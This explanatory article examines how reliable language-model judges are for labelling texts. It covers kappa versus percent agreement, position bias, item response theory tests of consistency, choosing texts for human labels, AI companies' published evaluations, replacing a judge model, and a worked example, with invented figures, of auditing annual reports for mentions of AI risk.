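An estimate of the share of texts that fit a description is off by the difference between false yeses and missed yeses, which overall accuracy doesn't show. A trend can be misleading if the judge's errors change over time. The developer may update the judge, or the texts may change. For example, "you" became more common deeper in comment threads, and Haiku's false alarms rose with it. Judging old texts again can reveal a change in the judge, but only new human labels can show whether it misreads new kinds of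 text.

When someone's case depends on a single label, good average accuracy doesn't ensure that the label is right. Automated graders at RAND, a research organisation, had normalized average errors of 9 to 25 percentage points. Even with an error of 9 points, an answer that deserves 75% could score 66% and fail if the pass mark is 70%.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, try to choose the best judges for each text. They train a program for each of ten models to predict, from features such as the text's length, readability and topic, whether the model's score will be close to a human expert's. The models predicted to come closest then score the text. These panels followed the experts' rankings of summaries and of answers based on retrieved documents better than single judges or fixed panels did. However, the test texts came from the same datasets as the training texts,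 so the predictions may not hold for new kinds of document. Two similar cases could also go to different panels, which would be hard to justify to a company that failed an audit.

### A minimum protocol

Norman and colleagues recommend five checks before anyone relies on a model judge:

1. Report kappa or alpha alongside percent agreement.
2. Show each pair of answers in both orders and measure position bias.
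3. Run the same prompt at least three times at temperature zero, without reusing stored answers.
4. Test the judge on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers.
5. If agreement between runs is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

These checks would catch Qwen 3 8B, which was consistent but strongly biased. MiniMax M2.7 changed its verdicts often, but the changes nearly cancelled out, so the checks would miss it unless researchers also reported the share of verdicts that changed. The protocol also doesn't include rewording the prompt or require either benchmark to resemble the texts in an audit.

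### Separating consistency from agreement with people

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, test whether a judge is consistent before they test whether it matches people. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. Here, each text takes the place of a student and each version of the prompt takes the place of a question. The probability that text $j$, with quality $\theta_j$, gets a rating of at least $k$ under prompt version $p$ is

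$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_j-\beta_{pk})}}$$

where $\beta_{pk}$ is the threshold for rating $k$ and $\alpha_p$ is how sharply that version separates texts near a threshold. This is the threshold model with a slightly different S-shaped curve and separate thresholds for each version of the prompt.

They gave seven models four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. A judge had to pass two tests of consistency. One is marginal reliability,

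$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_j)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_j)+\mathrm{E}[\sigma_j^2]}$$

where $\hat\theta_j$ is a text's estimated quality and $\sigma_j^2$ is the remaining uncertainty about it. This had to be at least 0.7. The other test looks at how much the estimated quality varies among texts with the same rating. That spread had to be similar under all four versions, with a standard deviation of no more than 10% of its average.

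No model passed both tests on every criterion. GPT-4o passed on 6 of the 14 criteria for text and none of the 6 for images. The tests can help locate a problem, since more detailed instructions usually made the spread more stable but hardly changed $\rho$. Step-by-step reasoning also often helped, though it made GPT-4o-mini's ratings of naturalness less stable.

The 0.7 cut-off doesn't suit yes-or-no predicates. The statistical model assumes that quality follows a bell curve, and a yes-or-no rating shows only which of two parts of that curve a text falls in. Even a perfectly consistent judge that used each rating equally often would therefore score only about 0.64 with two possible ratings, compared with 0.79 with three and 0.90 with five. This fits the results. On one set of chatbot conversations, all seven models scored between 0.34 and 0.53 for "understandability", a yes-or-no criterion.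 When Choi and colleagues changed three other criteria from three-point to five-point scales, every model scored at least 0.90.

A little inconsistency can raise $\rho$ for a yes-or-no predicate. If a tenth of the texts got a yes under some versions of the prompt and a no under others, those texts would form a middle group, and the limit on $\rho$ would rise from 0.64 to about 0.70. That may explain how "groundedness", the other yes-or-no criterion, reached 0.70 to 0.73.

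The spread test can miss a change in strictness. If a rewording lowered every rating by one point, the ratings would still group the texts in mostly the same way, so the spread would hardly change. A researcher who needs to estimate a share of texts should compare the fitted thresholds $\beta_{pk}$ instead.

Choi and colleagues compare judges with people by measuring the distance between the two distributions of estimated quality. This distance can be small even if the judge and the people prefer different texts. In their results, the distances were similar for texts and images, although the models' ratings correlated moderately with human ratings for texts and almost not at all for images. Testing consistency first is sensible, but the comparison with people should also check whether the labels agree on each text.

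### Choosing which texts people should label

Both approaches need human labels, which can be expensive. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) uses other models to choose which texts people label. Suppose an auditor can afford human labels for 100 of 1,000 reports. The judge and several other models label all 1,000, and the judge's average agreement with the other models is 0.70. The auditor then draws 20 random sets of 100 reports and has people label the set on which this agreement is closest to 0.70. A set with unusually many easy reports might have an agreement of 0.80, so it would not be chosen.

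In tests on 15 datasets, Metric Match reduced the average error in the estimated agreement between judge and people by 18.7% compared with a random sample, and it needed 32.5% fewer human labels for the same accuracy. It beat random selection in 84% of comparisons when estimating the agreement itself, but in 65% when determining whether a judge exceeded a set cut-off.

The method works only if the texts on which models tend to disagree with each other are also the texts on which the judge tends to disagree with people, so it can fail when models share a mistake. The chosen texts also aren't a simple random sample, so a researcher who wants to correct a reported share should draw a separate random sample.

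The next table compares what the main approaches can detect.

| Failure | Norman and colleagues | Choi and colleagues | Random human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different answers to the same prompt | Yes | Not separately | No |
| Preference for one position | Yes | Not applicable to ratings | Only as part of the total error |
| Sensitivity to small rewordings | No | Partly | No |
| Too many yeses | Not directly | In the thresholds | Yes |
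| Different errors in different groups | No | No | Yes, with enough labels in each group |

### What AI companies report

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests whether chatbots treat opposing political views equally. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports clinicians' ratings of responses to people in distress. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) uses an automated system to sort conversations by purpose.

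| | Political bias | Sensitive conversations | ChatGPT use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicate | Answers for opposing sides are similarly helpful | The response is desirable | The message is related to work |
| Judge | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Psychiatrists and psychologists | An automated classifier |
| Sample | 1,350 pairs of prompts, with 250 used to check agreement | More than 1,800 responses | 149 conversations used for validation |
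| Agreement | 92% with GPT-5, 94% with Claude Opus 4.1, 85% between people | 71–77% between experts | People often disagreed |

In Anthropic's test, a chatbot might have to argue for a Democratic health policy and then for a Republican one. The grader decides whether one answer is better or both are similarly helpful. *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the test's code and documentation, reports kappas of 0.55 with GPT-5 and 0.76 with Opus 4.1, and warns that most pairs are even-handed.

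A kappa of 0.55 at 92% agreement implies that the graders called about 90% of the pairs even-handed. When one grader found a pair uneven, which is what a bias test is meant to detect, the other would have agreed only about 60% of the time.

Anthropic concludes that the models were much more consistent than people, who agreed 85% of the time. That comparison depends on whether the people judged a similar mix of pairs. Their kappa would be about 0.17 if 90% of their pairs were also even-handed, and 0.70 if half were.

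Only the broad ranking of the models is reliable. Four models scored between 94% and 97%, GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%. Anthropic rightly treats the top four as similar, since the graders disagreed on 8% of labels. The two graders' overall scores had a correlation of 0.86, but there were only six models and one scored far below the rest, so the correlation is weak evidence for the order of the other five.

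For sensitive conversations, OpenAI gives the clinicians' percent agreement but no kappa. Kappa would be 0.42 to 0.54 if half the responses were undesirable, and 0.09 to 0.28 if a fifth were. The clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses from a new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. If they applied the same standard to both models, random disagreement would make this difference look smaller, so the comparison is more trustworthy than a verdict on any one response.

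The size of the improvement is less certain. For severe mental health symptoms, OpenAI estimates 65% fewer unsatisfactory responses in real use, while clinicians found 39% fewer on difficult conversations. On an automated test, the failure rate fell 89%, from 73% to 8%. The three figures come from different conversations and judges, and the clinicians compared against a different older model, so we can't tell from the gaps between the figures how much the judges differed.

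OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the automated tests contain cases chosen because earlier models handled them badly. Such cases are useful for comparing versions but can't show how often failures occur in ordinary use. Estimating frequency is especially hard for rare events. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a classifier that found every real case but wrongly flagged one in 10,000 other messages would report about twice the true share.

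OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports improvements of 16% to 52% in safe responses, and average scores of 4.93 out of 5 for the relevance of the model's safety notes and 4.34 for their accuracy. It doesn't report agreement between raters, so readers can't tell how much these scores depend on who or what assigned them.

Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a critique of the ChatGPT study, argues that 149 conversations are too few to validate labels for millions of messages. The sample is small, though the number of messages matters less than this suggests. If the classifier matched people on 90% of the 149 conversations, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 84% to 94%, and the range would be wider for any one type of conversation.

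The classifier's errors may matter less for the trend. According to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026), OpenAI found a steady decline in work-related messages on consumer accounts between July 2024 and December 2025. If the error rates stayed constant, the decline is real, though its measured size may be wrong. But people may not have used ChatGPT less for work. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which extends the sample to September 2026, covers only accounts generally managed by individuals. If employers moved their staff to business accounts, the work-related share would fall even if every label were correct.

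### Whether an answer complies with a constitution

AI companies also write specifications or constitutions, documents that set out how a model should behave. To check an answer against one, judges must interpret each principle and decide what to do when principles conflict.

In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of applying the same 30 or so principles, which models had inferred from people's choices between two chatbot answers. In one, a language model read the whole list and picked an answer. In the other, a model applied each principle separately, and the answer favoured by most principles won. The two methods agreed 73% of the time.

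Dong and colleagues cite this figure as agreement between "executors" of the same constitution. The judges chose between answers instead of deciding whether one answer complied, and the figure doesn't measure agreement between two judges who read a company's published rules. Each pair of answers appeared in both orders, so chance agreement should be about 50%, which makes kappa about 0.47.

Clifford and colleagues then had a model discard weak principles and rewrite unclear ones, which raised agreement between the two methods to 78%. Each method now matched people's original choices about 65% of the time. These figures imply that the methods agreed on the answer people had rejected in about 24% of comparisons.

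Models also disagreed about individual principles. When two models both judged that a principle applied, they agreed on which answer it favoured only 72% of the time. Clifford and colleagues attribute a substantial part of this disagreement to different interpretations. But one model repeated its own judgement only 80.5% of the time when rerun on the same principles, so about two thirds of the disagreement between models could be random variation between runs.

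The test by He and colleagues is closer to a compliance check, and the models also often disagreed there about rules adapted from Anthropic's principles. Anyone claiming that a chatbot follows its constitution 95% of the time therefore needs to quote the rules, name the judge, and explain how conflicts were handled.

### Replacing the judge

A new judge model may have a different threshold or weigh features differently, even with the same prompt. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one avoided the task or made a clearer and more persuasive argument, while Claude marked those pairs as uneven. The gap between the two graders' overall scores was largest for Llama 4, so subtracting the same number from every model's score wouldn't make the graders equivalent.

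When measuring whether answers acknowledge opposing views, Anthropic lowered the probability Claude needed for a yes from 0.5 to 0.1 so that Claude's labels would match GPT-5's as closely as possible. This makes the labels easier to compare, but it also shows that the reported share of yes labels depends on a threshold that the written description doesn't specify.

A judge can also change while keeping the same name. Norman and colleagues note that companies sometimes update hosted models silently, and they treat their results as a snapshot of March and April 2026. Choi and colleagues regard a substantially rewritten prompt as a new instrument that needs its own consistency test. OpenAI warns that its definitions of sensitive conversations will change, so "future measurements may not be directly comparable to past ones".

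If the old texts are still available, the simplest solution is to have the new judge label all of them. When privacy rules or cost prevent this, both judges can label a fixed set of texts so that their results can be compared. Suppose the old judge found that the description fit 30% of texts last year, and the new judge finds that it fits 36% this year. On a fixed set of 400 texts, the old judge applies the description to 120 and the new one to 140. Replacing the judge therefore added about 5 points, and the real rise was about 1 point.

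If the judges disagreed on 52 of the 400 texts, the 5-point adjustment would have a margin of error of about 3.5 points, not counting sampling error in the two yearly samples. The adjustment also assumes that the fixed set resembles the texts in both years. With human labels on the fixed set, the researcher can see which judge agrees more closely with people and estimate each judge's error rates.

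Researchers need to save the old judge's answers before its developer withdraws it. They should also keep some of the fixed set private, since a future model may have been trained on a public set and its labels.

### "Does this annual report mention AI risk?"

Suppose an auditor wants to know how many of 500 companies mention AI risk in their annual reports and to name those that don't. The figures in this example are invented.

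Two people first read 50 reports and agree on 36. In 9 of the 14 reports they disagree on, the report warns only that competitors might use AI better or that AI laws might raise costs. One reader counts this as AI risk and the other doesn't. A better model can't resolve this disagreement, because the description covers both harm that a company's AI might do and harm that AI might do to the company. The auditor cares about the first, so the revised question is whether the report states or implies that the company's own AI could cause harm.

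The readers try the new question on 100 different reports, since they might remember the old ones. Both answer yes for 42 and no for 48, which gives 90% agreement and a kappa of 0.80. This agreement is good enough to test a model.

The auditor has to test the model on whole reports, even if the model reads them one passage at a time. If the model wrongly accepts 5% of irrelevant passages and checks 20 passages per report, a report that never mentions such harm has a 64% chance of at least one false yes. The auditor therefore has the model review all the passages it accepted before giving one answer for the report. Few of these answers change with repeated runs or small rewordings, and most of those that do are for reports the readers had also disagreed about.

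The model says yes to 260 of the 500 reports, or 52%. People then label a random sample of 200.

| | People say yes | People say no |
|---|---|---|
| Model says yes | 90 | 14 |
| Model says no | 4 | 92 |

Kappa is 0.82, but the model assigns 10 too many yes labels in the sample. After correcting for this, the auditor can report that 47% of the texts fit the description, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

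The labels aren't good enough to compare industries. Of the 14 false yeses, 11 come from technology companies, whose reports describe AI products at length. The auditor has to collect more human labels from each industry or leave the comparison out.

The list of names needs the most work. At the error rates in the sample, about 10 of the 240 companies with a no would be listed wrongly, because they did mention harm from their AI. About 35 companies that belonged on the list would be missing because of a false yes. A reviewer can check a yes quickly by reading the passage the model relied on, but checking a no means searching the whole report. The auditor should have someone do that search and let each company respond before publishing its name.

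The auditor can therefore use the revised predicate to estimate the overall share, but can use it to name companies only after human review. If the readers had still disagreed about a quarter of the reports in the second trial, and their disagreements had no common cause, dropping the predicate would have been better. A narrower question, such as whether the report describes a specific harm that the company's AI has already caused, might have worked instead.
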